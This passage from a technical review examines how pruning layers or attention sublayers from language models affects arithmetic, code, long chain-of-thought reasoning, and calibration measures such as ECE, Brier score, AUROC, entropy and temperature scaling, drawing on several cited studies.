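| XL-Sum (summaries) | 30.0 | 27.2 | 28.7 |
| MBPP (code) | 42.3 | 30.7 | 32.4 |
| GSM8K | 48.6 | 16.8 | 41.2 |

The two versions have the same number of parameters and the same amount of training. They scored within five points of each other on every benchmark Sreenivas and colleagues report for both, except the math benchmark GSM8K, where the version with fewer layers scored 24 points lower. Removing parameters slightly lowered scores on many tasks, but removing layers lowered math scores much more.

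Shrestha and colleagues trained the 16-layer version further with their own healing method, and it scored 23.9% on GSM8K, about half the original score. They treat this result as only suggestive because NVIDIA's pruning and training differed from theirs in many ways. Sreenivas and colleagues used a longer program of math and code examples, general instructions and preference training, which brought the 16-layer version to 71.1% on GSM8K, compared with 79.8% for the narrower version and 83.8% for Meta's instruction-tuned Llama. The lost math ability was therefore largely recoverable, but only with extensive and well-chosen training.

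### Wrong digits and wrong brackets

A written solution can fail for reasons other than arithmetic, so Shrestha and colleagues tested simple arithmetic separately. They gave models 200 problems such as (7 + 5) − 6 and looked only at the first token after the prompt. They restricted the output to the ten digits, recorded the log-probability of the correct one, and checked whether it ranked first. With this test, the model writes no reasoning, and no program has to extract the answer from a longer text.

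Deleting a single layer near the middle of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lowered both the log-probability of the correct digit and the accuracy. With a quarter of the layers removed, accuracy averaged 29% across three model families. Healing (fine-tuning after pruning) raised accuracy, but not to its original level; Llama reached about 50%, compared with 60% before pruning. The 16-layer Minitron scored 13%, close to the 10% expected from guessing, while the model it came from scored 58%. Extra fine-tuning did not restore Minitron's accuracy.

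In these cases the top digit changed, so the missing layers had done more than adjust the model's confidence in an unchanged answer. The most sensitive layers were in the middle of Llama and deeper in Qwen2.5-7B, so the test doesn't locate arithmetic in the late layers of every model.

Similar mistakes appear in written solutions. In one example, a pruned model had to calculate how many eggs 32 chickens lay in a week if each lays six a day. It used the right operations but gave 32 × 6 as 364 instead of 192, and then 364 × 7 as 2,448 instead of 2,548.

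A single wrong character can make generated code fail. One pruned model wrote a plausible function for turning a list into a palindrome, but closed a square bracket with a round one, so the program couldn't run. Deleting layer 23 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct sharply increased mismatched parentheses. After healing, models that had lost a quarter of their layers still made such mistakes and also used undefined variables. Code that did run often gave the wrong result.

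Earlier studies mostly attributed pruned models' failure on written tasks to repetitive text. Shrestha and colleagues measured how often models repeated sequences of four tokens and found that repetition can't be the whole explanation. The deletions that most harmed math and code in Llama and Qwen left the text largely normal. Deleting layer 24 of Mistral made the text much more repetitive, but scores held up because the model gave a valid answer before rambling.

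### Long reasoning with one or two layers missing

Repetition is a bigger problem for models that reason over thousands of tokens. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) removed one to three layers from two such models, Qwen3-8B and s1.1-7B. The latter is a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on 1,000 long worked solutions. They used ShortGPT, LaCo, and a rule that keeps the final layer and deletes the ones just before it. They then varied the thinking length from 512 to 8,192 tokens, because intact reasoning models usually do better when they think for longer.

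The hardest test was AIME24, a set of 30 problems from a mathematics competition. Across the three pruning methods, Qwen3-8B with one of its 36 layers removed solved an average of 35% of the problems with the shortest thinking budget and 45% with the longest. Removing a second layer lowered these averages to 8% and 15%. By contrast, the model's accuracy on MMLU declined only gradually as ShortGPT removed more layers.

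The paper is inconsistent about the effect of removing one layer. According to its introduction, performance on AIME24 collapses, but according to its detailed results, Qwen3-8B largely keeps its ability to benefit from longer thinking. The averages above support the milder description. Scores also depended on the pruning method, and after light fine-tuning, the best scores with one layer removed ranged from 27% with LaCo to 60% with the simple rule, though each problem is worth more than three percentage points. The other model, s1.1-7B, was more fragile. Removing one layer weakened it considerably, and with two removed, longer thinking brought no improvement.

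Wang and colleagues counted a response as looping if it repeated some sequence of 30 tokens at least ten times. The table gives the share of responses that looped, before any fine-tuning:

| Method and layers removed | Qwen3-8B | s1.1-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 30% |
| ShortGPT, one | 40% | 83% |
| ShortGPT, two | 100% | 87% |
| Layers before the final one, one | 53% | 97% |
| Layers before the final one, two | 87% | 63% |
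| LaCo, one | 3% | 77% |
| LaCo, two | 10% | 100% |

In one example, s1.1-7B with a layer removed correctly found that 17 is the smallest prime whose square divides some number of the form $n^4 + 1$. It then kept repeating the same statement about divisibility by 17 instead of moving to the next step.

Fine-tuning all the weights reduced loops to 3% or less in every case, but accuracy did not recover. On the same problem, the fine-tuned model stopped looping but chose 11 as the prime, after claiming that 625 leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 11 (it leaves 9). According to an automated judge, fine-tuned s1.1-7B also checked its work and backtracked about as often as it originally had, even though its accuracy had not recovered.

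The results for Qwen3-8B also show that loops cause only some of the failures. After LaCo merged away two layers, the model looped no more often than the intact model, but it solved at most 17% of the AIME problems even after fine-tuning with LoRA.

Changing how the model picks tokens did not restore the lost accuracy either. With one layer missing and the longest thinking budget, a strong penalty on repeated tokens cut Qwen3-8B's average accuracy from 48% to 12%. Math requires a model to repeat numbers and symbols, which may be why the penalty did so much harm. Wang and colleagues also sampled up to 32 solutions per problem and counted a problem as solved if any was correct. Extra samples raised the scores, but models missing two or more layers still scored far below the intact model.

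The layers that seem safest to remove can depend on the kind of text used to score them. Wang and colleagues found that the three layers with the lowest BI in Qwen3-8B were 20, 17 and 21 on books, but 2, 3 and 1 on math problems. In Llama-3.1-8B, the eight lowest-scoring layers were between 21 and 29 on both kinds of text. The pruned Llama whose arithmetic accuracy fell from 60% to 50% was therefore probably missing late layers, even though deleting a single layer did the most damage near the middle.

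### Recognizing an answer and producing it

The studies so far compare different tests on different questions. Song and colleagues kept the questions the same and changed only the scoring. They deleted one layer at a time from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and scored each model on MMLU with three methods. Two methods compared the likelihoods of supplied answers, and the third had the model generate text until it gave an answer.

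Removing layers lowered accuracy much under likelihood scoring only when they were the earliest ones, but with generation, accuracy also fell substantially when middle and deep layers were removed. Likelihood scoring alone would therefore have made most of those layers look unnecessary. Some of the drop with generation may come from lost formatting, though, because a program has to find the answer in the generated text.

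Their GSM8K tests suggest that reasoning doesn't depend only on the late layers. In Qwen3-8B, deleting layer 6, 23 or 35 alone caused especially large drops in score, of more than 50 points in the worst cases. Layer 35 is the final layer, since numbering starts at 0, and removing certain single attention heads there lowered the score by about 60 points. In Llama-3.1-8B, the sensitive layers were early and middle ones. Shrestha and colleagues found a similar difference between Llama and an older Qwen model on arithmetic.

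The most detailed comparison of recognition and production uses weight pruning, which sets individual weights to zero but keeps every layer. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, zeroed half the weights of Qwen3-8B with a method called WANDA. They then asked the model questions about short passages in nine languages, first without answer options and then with four. They used several languages because the same pruning harmed some much more than others. Accuracy without options fell by 1.1 points in English and 21.3 in Swahili.

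The pruned model still picked the right option but no longer wrote the right answer on about 28% of the questions that the intact model had answered correctly in both multiple-choice and written form. The share was 12% in English, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali. On these questions, the first token of the correct answer had a median rank of 3.5 out of a vocabulary of about 152,000, compared with 17 on questions that the intact model had already failed. The correct token usually ranked behind two or three others, so it was not chosen, because the software always takes the most likely token.

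If the correct answer is still among a pruned model's likely outputs, drawing several samples should find it. Wen and colleagues tested this with ten random samples per question. Pruning lowered the accuracy of the single most likely output from 46.9% to 37.8%, but the share of questions with a correct answer among the ten samples hardly changed, from 57.0% to 56.3%. Adding one worked example to the prompt also helped, reducing the gap between the intact and pruned models in Swahili from 23.5 points to 5.5.

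The effect did not appear in Qwen3 models smaller than 8 billion parameters. Pruning harmed their multiple-choice answers at least as much as their written ones, so they could no longer pick out many correct answers even when they saw them. The scoring may also exaggerate some failures. Asked when the Azores were discovered, the intact model answered "Around 1427" and the pruned model answered "the 15th century", which the software marked wrong although it is correct, though less precise.

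Two of the layer-pruning experiments come close to Wen and colleagues' test. Shrestha and colleagues measured the probability of the correct first token after deleting layers, but only for digits, and they reported accuracy rather than the token's rank. Song and colleagues compared multiple choice with generation, but they reported overall scores rather than results for each question. To repeat Wen and colleagues' test under layer pruning, researchers would delete layers, select the questions on which only the written answer failed, and record the correct first token's rank.

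### Three explanations for the order

Errors could accumulate as a model writes. If a solution needs 200 correct tokens and each has a 99.9% chance of being right, the whole solution succeeds 82% of the time. If pruning lowers the chance per token to 99.8%, success falls to 67%, although accuracy on any one token hardly changes. Over 1,000 tokens, the same change cuts success from 37% to 14%. Real models can correct some mistakes, so this calculation overstates the effect, but accumulated errors explain why accuracy on long competition problems falls after one or two layers are deleted while MMLU scores barely change. They can't explain the results on the arithmetic test, in which the model produces a single digit, or on HellaSwag, in which it writes nothing.

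Another explanation is that in some tasks the leading tokens have closer scores, so a small disturbance can change which one ranks first. A model writing freely has far more possible alternatives to the right token than one choosing among four letters. This would explain why quantization alone flipped many GSM8K answers in Dutta and colleagues' tests. It also fits Wen and colleagues' near misses.

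Of the three explanations, this one is the most compatible with the idea that late layers refine confidence. Even if those layers only widen the lead of a right token that was already ahead, deleting them can change the answer. But sampling should easily recover such near misses, as it did after weight pruning, and it did not close the gap on AIME24 after two layer deletions. Accuracy alone can't confirm or rule out this explanation on the arithmetic test, because it doesn't show whether the correct digit fell to second place or to ninth.

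The remaining explanation is that the deleted layers performed steps that the task needs. Layers run one after another, so a model with half as many has fewer steps to build on earlier results before it outputs a token. The best evidence comes from the two Minitron models, which had the same size and training but very different GSM8K scores. *Transformer Layers as Painters* also supports this explanation, because it found that running middle layers in parallel hurt GSM8K much more abruptly than other benchmarks.

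After the longer training, however, the GSM8K gap between the two Minitron versions shrank from 24 points to 9, so the remaining 16 layers had learned to do much of the math that the original model did with 32.

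## Which measures of confidence fail first when layers are removed

If late layers mainly adjust confidence, removing them should make a model's confidence unreliable before it changes many answers. Testing this requires more than one measure. The usual choice, expected calibration error (ECE), compares confidence with accuracy, so it can rise even when confidence hasn't changed and fall even when the model has become worse.

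### What ECE leaves out

In the earlier four-option example, halving the logits lowered the model's confidence in its top answer from 0.69 to 0.47. If a model gave the original probabilities on every question in a test and got 70% of the questions right, halving its logits would raise its ECE from 0.01 to 0.23 without changing any answers.

ECE detects this kind of damage well, but it doesn't measure whether confidence is higher on right answers than on wrong ones. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures this as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Ties count as half, so a model with the same confidence on every question scores 0.5.

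The Brier score responds to both problems. It is the average squared difference between the confidence $c_i$ in each answer and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - o_i)^2$$

The table compares three versions of a model that give the same answers to 100 questions and get 70 right. Lower scores are better. The intact version has a confidence of 0.9 on 50 questions and gets 45 of them right. It has a confidence of 0.5 on the other 50 and gets 25 right.

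| Version | Confidence on each half | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.9 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| Lower confidence everywhere | 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.74 |
| Same confidence everywhere | 0.7 and 0.7 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |

The Brier score rises equally in both damaged versions, while ECE worsens only in the first and AUROC only in the second. Adding 0.2 to every confidence would fully repair the first version, but adding a constant can't repair the second, because its confidence is no longer higher on easy questions than on hard ones.

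Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability, whichever answer is right:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

With four options, entropy ranges from 0 bits, when one option has all the probability, to 2 bits, when all four are equally likely. Halving the logits in the example raises the entropy from 1.34 to 1.82 bits. Entropy also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the options below the top answer. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.4, 0 and 0 have an entropy of 0.97 bits, but if the last three options share the 0.4 equally, the entropy is 1.60 bits, although the confidence is still 0.6.

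*Influences on LLM Calibration* (2025) reports ECE, Brier scores and AUROC for unpruned models. For small models answering science questions without worked examples, recalibrating the answer probabilities lowered ECE from 0.204 to 0.068 and the Brier score from 0.229 to 0.199. AUROC stayed at 0.713, so the recalibrated confidence values were closer to the real accuracy but no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

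### Removing attention sublayers from five models

Tropeano and colleagues measured calibration in Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B as they removed up to 16 attention sublayers from each. They ranked the sublayers by Block Influence (BI), the score that ShortGPT uses for whole layers, and removed the lowest-ranked ones first. Most of these were in later layers. They kept all the MLP sublayers and did no healing.

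The tests used eight datasets. ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA have four options per question, often several words long. The other five have short labels. BoolQ and RTE ask yes/no or true/false questions about a passage, while TweetEval, Rotten Tomatoes and SST-2 ask about the sentiment of a short text.

Calibration did not consistently fail before accuracy. With eight sublayers removed, expected calibration error (ECE) rose in 22 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset, fell in 17 and stayed the same in one. Accuracy fell in 30 combinations, but by 6 percentage points or more in only four. With 16 sublayers removed, ECE was higher than in the intact model in 31 combinations, but accuracy had often fallen sharply too.

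These cases show how varied the results were:

| Model | Dataset | Accuracy with 0, 8 and 16 removed | ECE with 0, 8 and 16 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | ARC-Easy | 76.3%, 74.2%, 61.4% | 0.094, 0.107, 0.199 |
| Llama-3-8B | ARC-Challenge | 51.3%, 49.7%, 33.1% | 0.306, 0.319, 0.458 |
| Llama-2-7B | BoolQ | 77.7%, 76.5%, 64.6% | 0.029, 0.071, 0.034 |
| Llama-2-7B | RTE | 62.8%, 59.9%, 58.1% | 0.032, 0.131, 0.093 |
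| Llama-3-8B | TweetEval | 52.0%, 62.4%, 35.0% | 0.098, 0.082, 0.282 |
| Qwen3-8B | SST-2 | 91.9%, 91.3%, 84.3% | 0.058, 0.041, 0.040 |
| Qwen3-4B | SST-2 | 89.9%, 88.4%, 50.9% | 0.088, 0.037, 0.461 |

ECE mostly changed gradually on the four-option datasets, but on the datasets with short labels it often jumped up and down from one removal to the next. Llama-2-7B's accuracy on TweetEval stayed between 44% and 48% over the first 12 removals, while its ECE ranged from 0.050 to 0.191.

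Tropeano and colleagues suggest that label length explains the difference. If a label is a single token, noise in that token's probability affects the confidence directly, whereas noise may average out over a longer answer. But the datasets also differ in subject and number of options. Su and colleagues found on BoolQ that pruning can also shift a model's preference for one label, which would change both confidence and accuracy. Llama-2-7B scored exactly 49.1% on SST-2 at nearly every stage of pruning, which suggests that it was giving almost every text the same label.

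### When confidence stays and accuracy changes

ECE can rise without a change in confidence if accuracy falls. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. For Llama-2-7B on ARC-Challenge, this sum is 0.80 for the intact model (0.434 + 0.366) and 0.80 with 16 sublayers removed (0.365 + 0.436). In the other four models, the sum falls by 0.03 to 0.06, while accuracy falls by 0.13 to 0.19.

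These models apparently became wrong more often while remaining almost as confident. If the removed sublayers only adjusted confidence, one would expect nearly the reverse. However, the sums are only upper limits on average confidence. If some bins were underconfident, average confidence was lower and may have changed more. Tropeano and colleagues suggest that it falls as pruning continues, but their tables don't list it.

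ECE can also rise because accuracy improves. After losing one attention sublayer, Mistral-7B's accuracy on SST-2 rose from 68.9% to 79.0%, and its ECE doubled from 0.105 to 0.213. If the model was underconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 0.58 before and after the removal.

The tables also give a rough idea of how many answers changed. Tropeano and colleagues checked each change in accuracy with McNemar's test, which uses only the questions where an answer switched between right and wrong. If $b$ answers became right and $c$ became wrong, the change in accuracy is significant at the usual 5% level when approximately:

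$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} > 3.84$$

Llama-3-8B answered 25 more of the 872 SST-2 questions correctly with three attention sublayers removed, but the change was not statistically significant. A net change of 25 can be insignificant only if at least about 150 answers, or one in six, switched between right and wrong, in both directions. Llama-2-7B's accuracy on Rotten Tomatoes fell by four percentage points with 14 sublayers removed, and the same reasoning implies that at least 40% of its answers switched.

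Both datasets have only two labels, so a shift in label preference could explain many of these switches. Even so, a small change in accuracy on these tasks is not evidence that the answers stayed the same and only confidence changed.

### When ECE improves in a worse model

For the Qwen models, ECE often fell on the sentiment datasets. The intact models were overconfident there, and Tropeano and colleagues suggest that pruning lowered their confidence along with their accuracy, which narrowed the gap between the two. On SST-2, removing 14 sublayers from Qwen3-8B reduced its accuracy from 91.9% to 89.0% and its ECE from 0.058 to 0.017. Adding accuracy and ECE as before gives an average confidence of about 98% for the intact model and 91% for the pruned one. Confidence therefore seems to have dropped by about 7 percentage points and accuracy by only 3.

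Qwen3-4B's result on TweetEval comes closest to what the confidence argument predicts. With 16 sublayers removed, accuracy fell from 65.0% to 60.8%, the upper limit on average confidence fell from 0.95 to 0.64, and ECE improved from 0.296 to 0.031. But accuracy had moved between about 55% and 67% as sublayers were removed, so the model's answers were changing too. The same 16 removals left the model near chance on the other two sentiment datasets, with an ECE of 0.398 on Rotten Tomatoes and 0.461 on SST-2.

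A model can get much worse and still have a lower ECE. When Tropeano and colleagues removed 13 sublayers from Mistral-7B, its accuracy on BoolQ fell from 83.6% to 73.1%, yet its ECE fell from 0.074 to 0.022. AUROC would show whether the pruned model's confidence still separated its right answers from its wrong ones, and the Brier score would show whether its probabilities had become less accurate overall.

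### Which words confidence depends on

A model can keep the same accuracy and ECE while its confidence comes to depend on different parts of the input. Tropeano and colleagues looked for this with LIME and Kernel SHAP, which delete different combinations of words and estimate how much each word contributed to the model's confidence. They then deleted the highest-ranked 10% to 50% of the tokens and averaged the drop in confidence, a score called comprehensiveness. Sufficiency is the drop in confidence when only the highest-ranked tokens remain. They calculated both scores on 200 examples per dataset.

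The largest early change was in Llama-3-8B on BoolQ. Removing one attention sublayer left accuracy at 82% and ECE at about 0.06, but the LIME results changed sharply. Comprehensiveness, the drop in the model's confidence when the words LIME ranked highest are deleted, fell from 0.384 to 0.088. Sufficiency, the drop when only those words are kept, rose from 0.127 to 0.349. Kernel SHAP showed smaller changes in the same directions. Comprehensiveness under LIME then returned to 0.272 with two sublayers removed and 0.369 with three.

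Here the explanation scores changed before accuracy or ECE did. The change may come partly from the explanation method, because comprehensiveness also falls if LIME fails to find the words the model uses. The score also recovered after more layers were removed, so it can't simply measure accumulating damage.

In other cases the change lasted longer. With eight sublayers removed, Llama-2-7B's comprehensiveness on BoolQ fell from 0.282 to 0.112 and stayed low after that, although accuracy had dropped by only about one percentage point. Human annotators had marked the words they considered relevant in a small sample of texts. Pruning only slightly reduced the overlap between those words and the ones ranked highest for each model, so the explanations could still look reasonable when they described the model's behavior less well.

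### Attention and MLP sublayers

Tropeano and colleagues removed only attention sublayers because removing them usually harms a model much less than removing MLP sublayers. They cite earlier experiments in which removing four MLP sublayers from Mistral-7B lowered its MMLU accuracy from over 60% to under 30%, while accuracy stayed above 60% with 12 attention sublayers removed. In another study they cite, removing eight MLP sublayers lowered Mistral's average accuracy across several tasks from 70.3% to 53.4%, while removing eight attention sublayers lowered it only to 69.7%.

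Removing attention sublayers also damages a model much less than removing whole layers. *Entropy-Based Block Pruning for Efficient Large Language Models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested both on Llama-3.1-8B using 11 multiple-choice benchmarks. The intact model averaged 62.8%. The average was 62.7% after removing the eight attention sublayers whose outputs were most similar to their inputs, and 38.2% after removing eight whole layers with ShortGPT.

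The attention experiments left all the late MLPs in place, which limits what the calibration results can show about late layers. Lad and colleagues found that many neurons in late MLPs directly raise or lower the scores of particular tokens, so these MLPs are a likely place for confidence to be adjusted. The five models also have only 4 to 8 billion parameters, and Tropeano and colleagues used one prompt format per dataset, without worked examples.

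A brief search found no study of language models with layers removed that reports Brier scores, AUROC, the entropy of the output, or the confidence that a model states in words. It is therefore not yet possible to say which of these measures fails first.

### Choosing layers by entropy

Some pruning methods use entropy to decide which layers to remove. They don't measure calibration afterward, but they offer indirect evidence about whether the layers that make a model more confident can be removed safely.

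EntroDrop, the method of Yang and colleagues, measures the entropy of the numbers in the residual stream rather than that of the output probabilities. In both Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, this entropy fell over the first three layers and then rose through most of the rest. EntroDrop keeps the early layers and removes the later ones that increase the entropy least:

$$\Delta H^{l} = H(Z^{l}) - H(Z^{l-1})$$

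Here $Z^l$ is the stream after layer $l$. High entropy in $Z^l$ means that the numbers in the stream are widely spread. It does not directly measure uncertainty over the next token, and the two can move in opposite directions. In the late layers, Lad and colleagues found that the output distribution narrows, while Yang and colleagues found that the entropy of the stream rises.

With eight layers removed from Llama-3.1-8B, EntroDrop kept average accuracy at 51.3%, compared with 38.2% for ShortGPT. The two methods had identical scores on every benchmark with 12 layers removed, and ShortGPT was slightly ahead with 16 removed. When only attention sublayers were removed from this model, EntroDrop did better than cosine similarity only with 16 removed. These results support using EntroDrop for pruning in some settings, but they provide no evidence about confidence.

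Jo, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Task-aware Block Pruning with Output Distribution Signals for Large Language Models*, used the entropy of the output instead. Their method, TaBP, decodes answer probabilities after each layer, much as the logit lens does, for 1,024 multiple-choice science questions. It restricts the output to the answer options, so the entropy reflects uncertainty about the answer. The main version scores a layer by how often it makes the model less uncertain:

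$$\text{score}(\ell) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[H_\ell^{(n)} < H_{\ell-1}^{(n)}\right]$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if entropy fell at layer $\ell$ on question $n$, and 0 otherwise. A layer that lowered entropy on 800 of 1,000 questions would score 0.8. TaBP removes the lowest-scoring layers in the second half of the model, so it keeps the late layers that most often concentrate probability on fewer options.

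The table gives Llama-3-8B's average accuracy on seven multiple-choice benchmarks, without healing. SLEB and ShortenedLLaMA remove the layers whose deletion raises perplexity least. The intact model scored 76.5%.

| Layers removed | TaBP | SLEB | ShortenedLLaMA | EntroDrop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 32 | 74.6% | 72.8% | 73.5% | 67.8% |
| 4 of 32 | 70.5% | 69.3% | 65.3% | 51.1% |
| 8 of 32 | 60.9% | 56.6% | 56.6% | 47.5% |

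TaBP's advantage at eight layers depends heavily on BoolQ, where it scored 64.3% and SLEB scored 42.1%. Without BoolQ, its lead over SLEB shrinks from 4.4 percentage points to 1.4. On ARC-Easy, which supplied TaBP's sample questions, SLEB scored 61.8% and TaBP scored 53.8%. Jo and colleagues also chose the best-performing version of TaBP for each model, which probably makes the method look better than it is.

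Another version scores layers by the average size of the change in entropy, whether up or down. It averaged 56.0% with eight layers removed and the original unembedding matrix used at every layer, compared with 62.9% for the version that counts decreases. The direction of the change was therefore more useful than its size for choosing which layers to keep.

TaBP does well by keeping the layers that lower entropy, although these might seem the safest to remove if they only made the model more confident in a settled answer. These layers may help determine the answer. For instance, entropy falls when the probabilities of two options go from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.1 and 0.9, even though the top answer changes. The layers could also keep an already settled answer from changing, because a wider lead is harder to overturn when other layers are missing. To decide between these explanations, researchers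 would have to remove only the layers with the highest scores and count the changed answers.

### A test with one temperature

Temperature scaling, which changes a model's confidence but never its top answer, is a more direct way to separate changes in confidence from other damage. Researchers would divide all the pruned model's logits by a single number $T$, chosen to minimize cross-entropy loss on half of the questions, and then measure the loss on the other half. If pruning had only multiplied every logit by the same factor, the right $T$ would undo it completely. In the four-option example, where the logits were halved, $T = 0.5$ restores the original probabilities and raises confidence from 0.47 back to 0.69.

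Changing the temperature can't repair a changed answer. Suppose the original logits are 2, 0.5, 0 and −0.5, and A is correct, so the loss is 0.37. Pruning swaps the first two logits, which puts B first and raises the loss to 1.87. Raising the temperature flattens the probabilities and lowers the loss toward 1.39, the value for guessing among four options, but no temperature brings it back to 0.37. Any extra loss that remains after fitting $T$ is damage beyond a uniform change of confidence.

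For a fair comparison, the intact model needs its own fitted temperature. Otherwise the correction might remove overconfidence that was there before pruning and make the damage look smaller than it is. The test would also have to count changed answers, because a layer might raise confidence on easy questions and lower it on hard ones without changing any answer, and a single temperature could not reproduce that effect.

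Measured confidence also depends on whether it is computed over the answer letters or the whole vocabulary. Pruning may move probability from the answer letters to unrelated tokens, and a temperature that corrects the spread among the letters may not move it back. Researchers could fit separate temperatures for the answer letters and the whole vocabulary to see how much of the damage lies outside the answer letters.

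A brief search found no one who has run this test on a language model with layers removed. Part of the result is predictable for Shrestha and colleagues' arithmetic questions, on which a pruned and healed Llama's first-digit accuracy fell from 60% to 50%. Changing the temperature could not recover those ten percentage points, because it would leave the same digit ranked first.

The nearest experiment removes image tokens rather than layers. *Confidence under Visual Token Pruning* (2026) examines models that discard most of the tokens representing an image, keeping 64, and then answer yes/no questions about which objects are present. The researchers fitted temperatures on half of the images and tested them on the rest.

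The temperature fitted to the unpruned model did not transfer well to the pruned models. It left ECE at 0.178 for the pruning method FastV and raised ECE from below 0.01 to about 0.04 for two other methods. Fitting a separate temperature to each pruned model brought ECE to 0.07 or less in every case. But AUROC under FastV remained at 0.674, compared with 0.801 for the unpruned model. Temperature scaling cannot change AUROC when there are only two options, because it keeps the questions in the same order of confidence. The pruned model's confidence could therefore match its accuracy on average and still distinguish right answers from wrong ones less well than the unpruned model's confidence did.

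A correction that also used the predicted answer raised AUROC to at least 0.81 for every pruning method. It worked because most errors were "no" answers when the object was present, so the correction could learn to assign lower confidence to "no" than to "yes". *Confidence under Visual Token Pruning* notes that the correction has no direct counterpart for open-ended answers. On another set of image questions, agreement among ten sampled answers separated right from wrong answers less well than the probability of the model's most likely answer did.

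The same pattern may not appear in layer-pruned models, because deleting layers removes steps of computation, while discarding image tokens removes evidence from the input. If it did appear, fitting a temperature would correct most of the models' ECE but leave their AUROC low, and the damage would look like a simple loss of confidence to anyone who measured only ECE.
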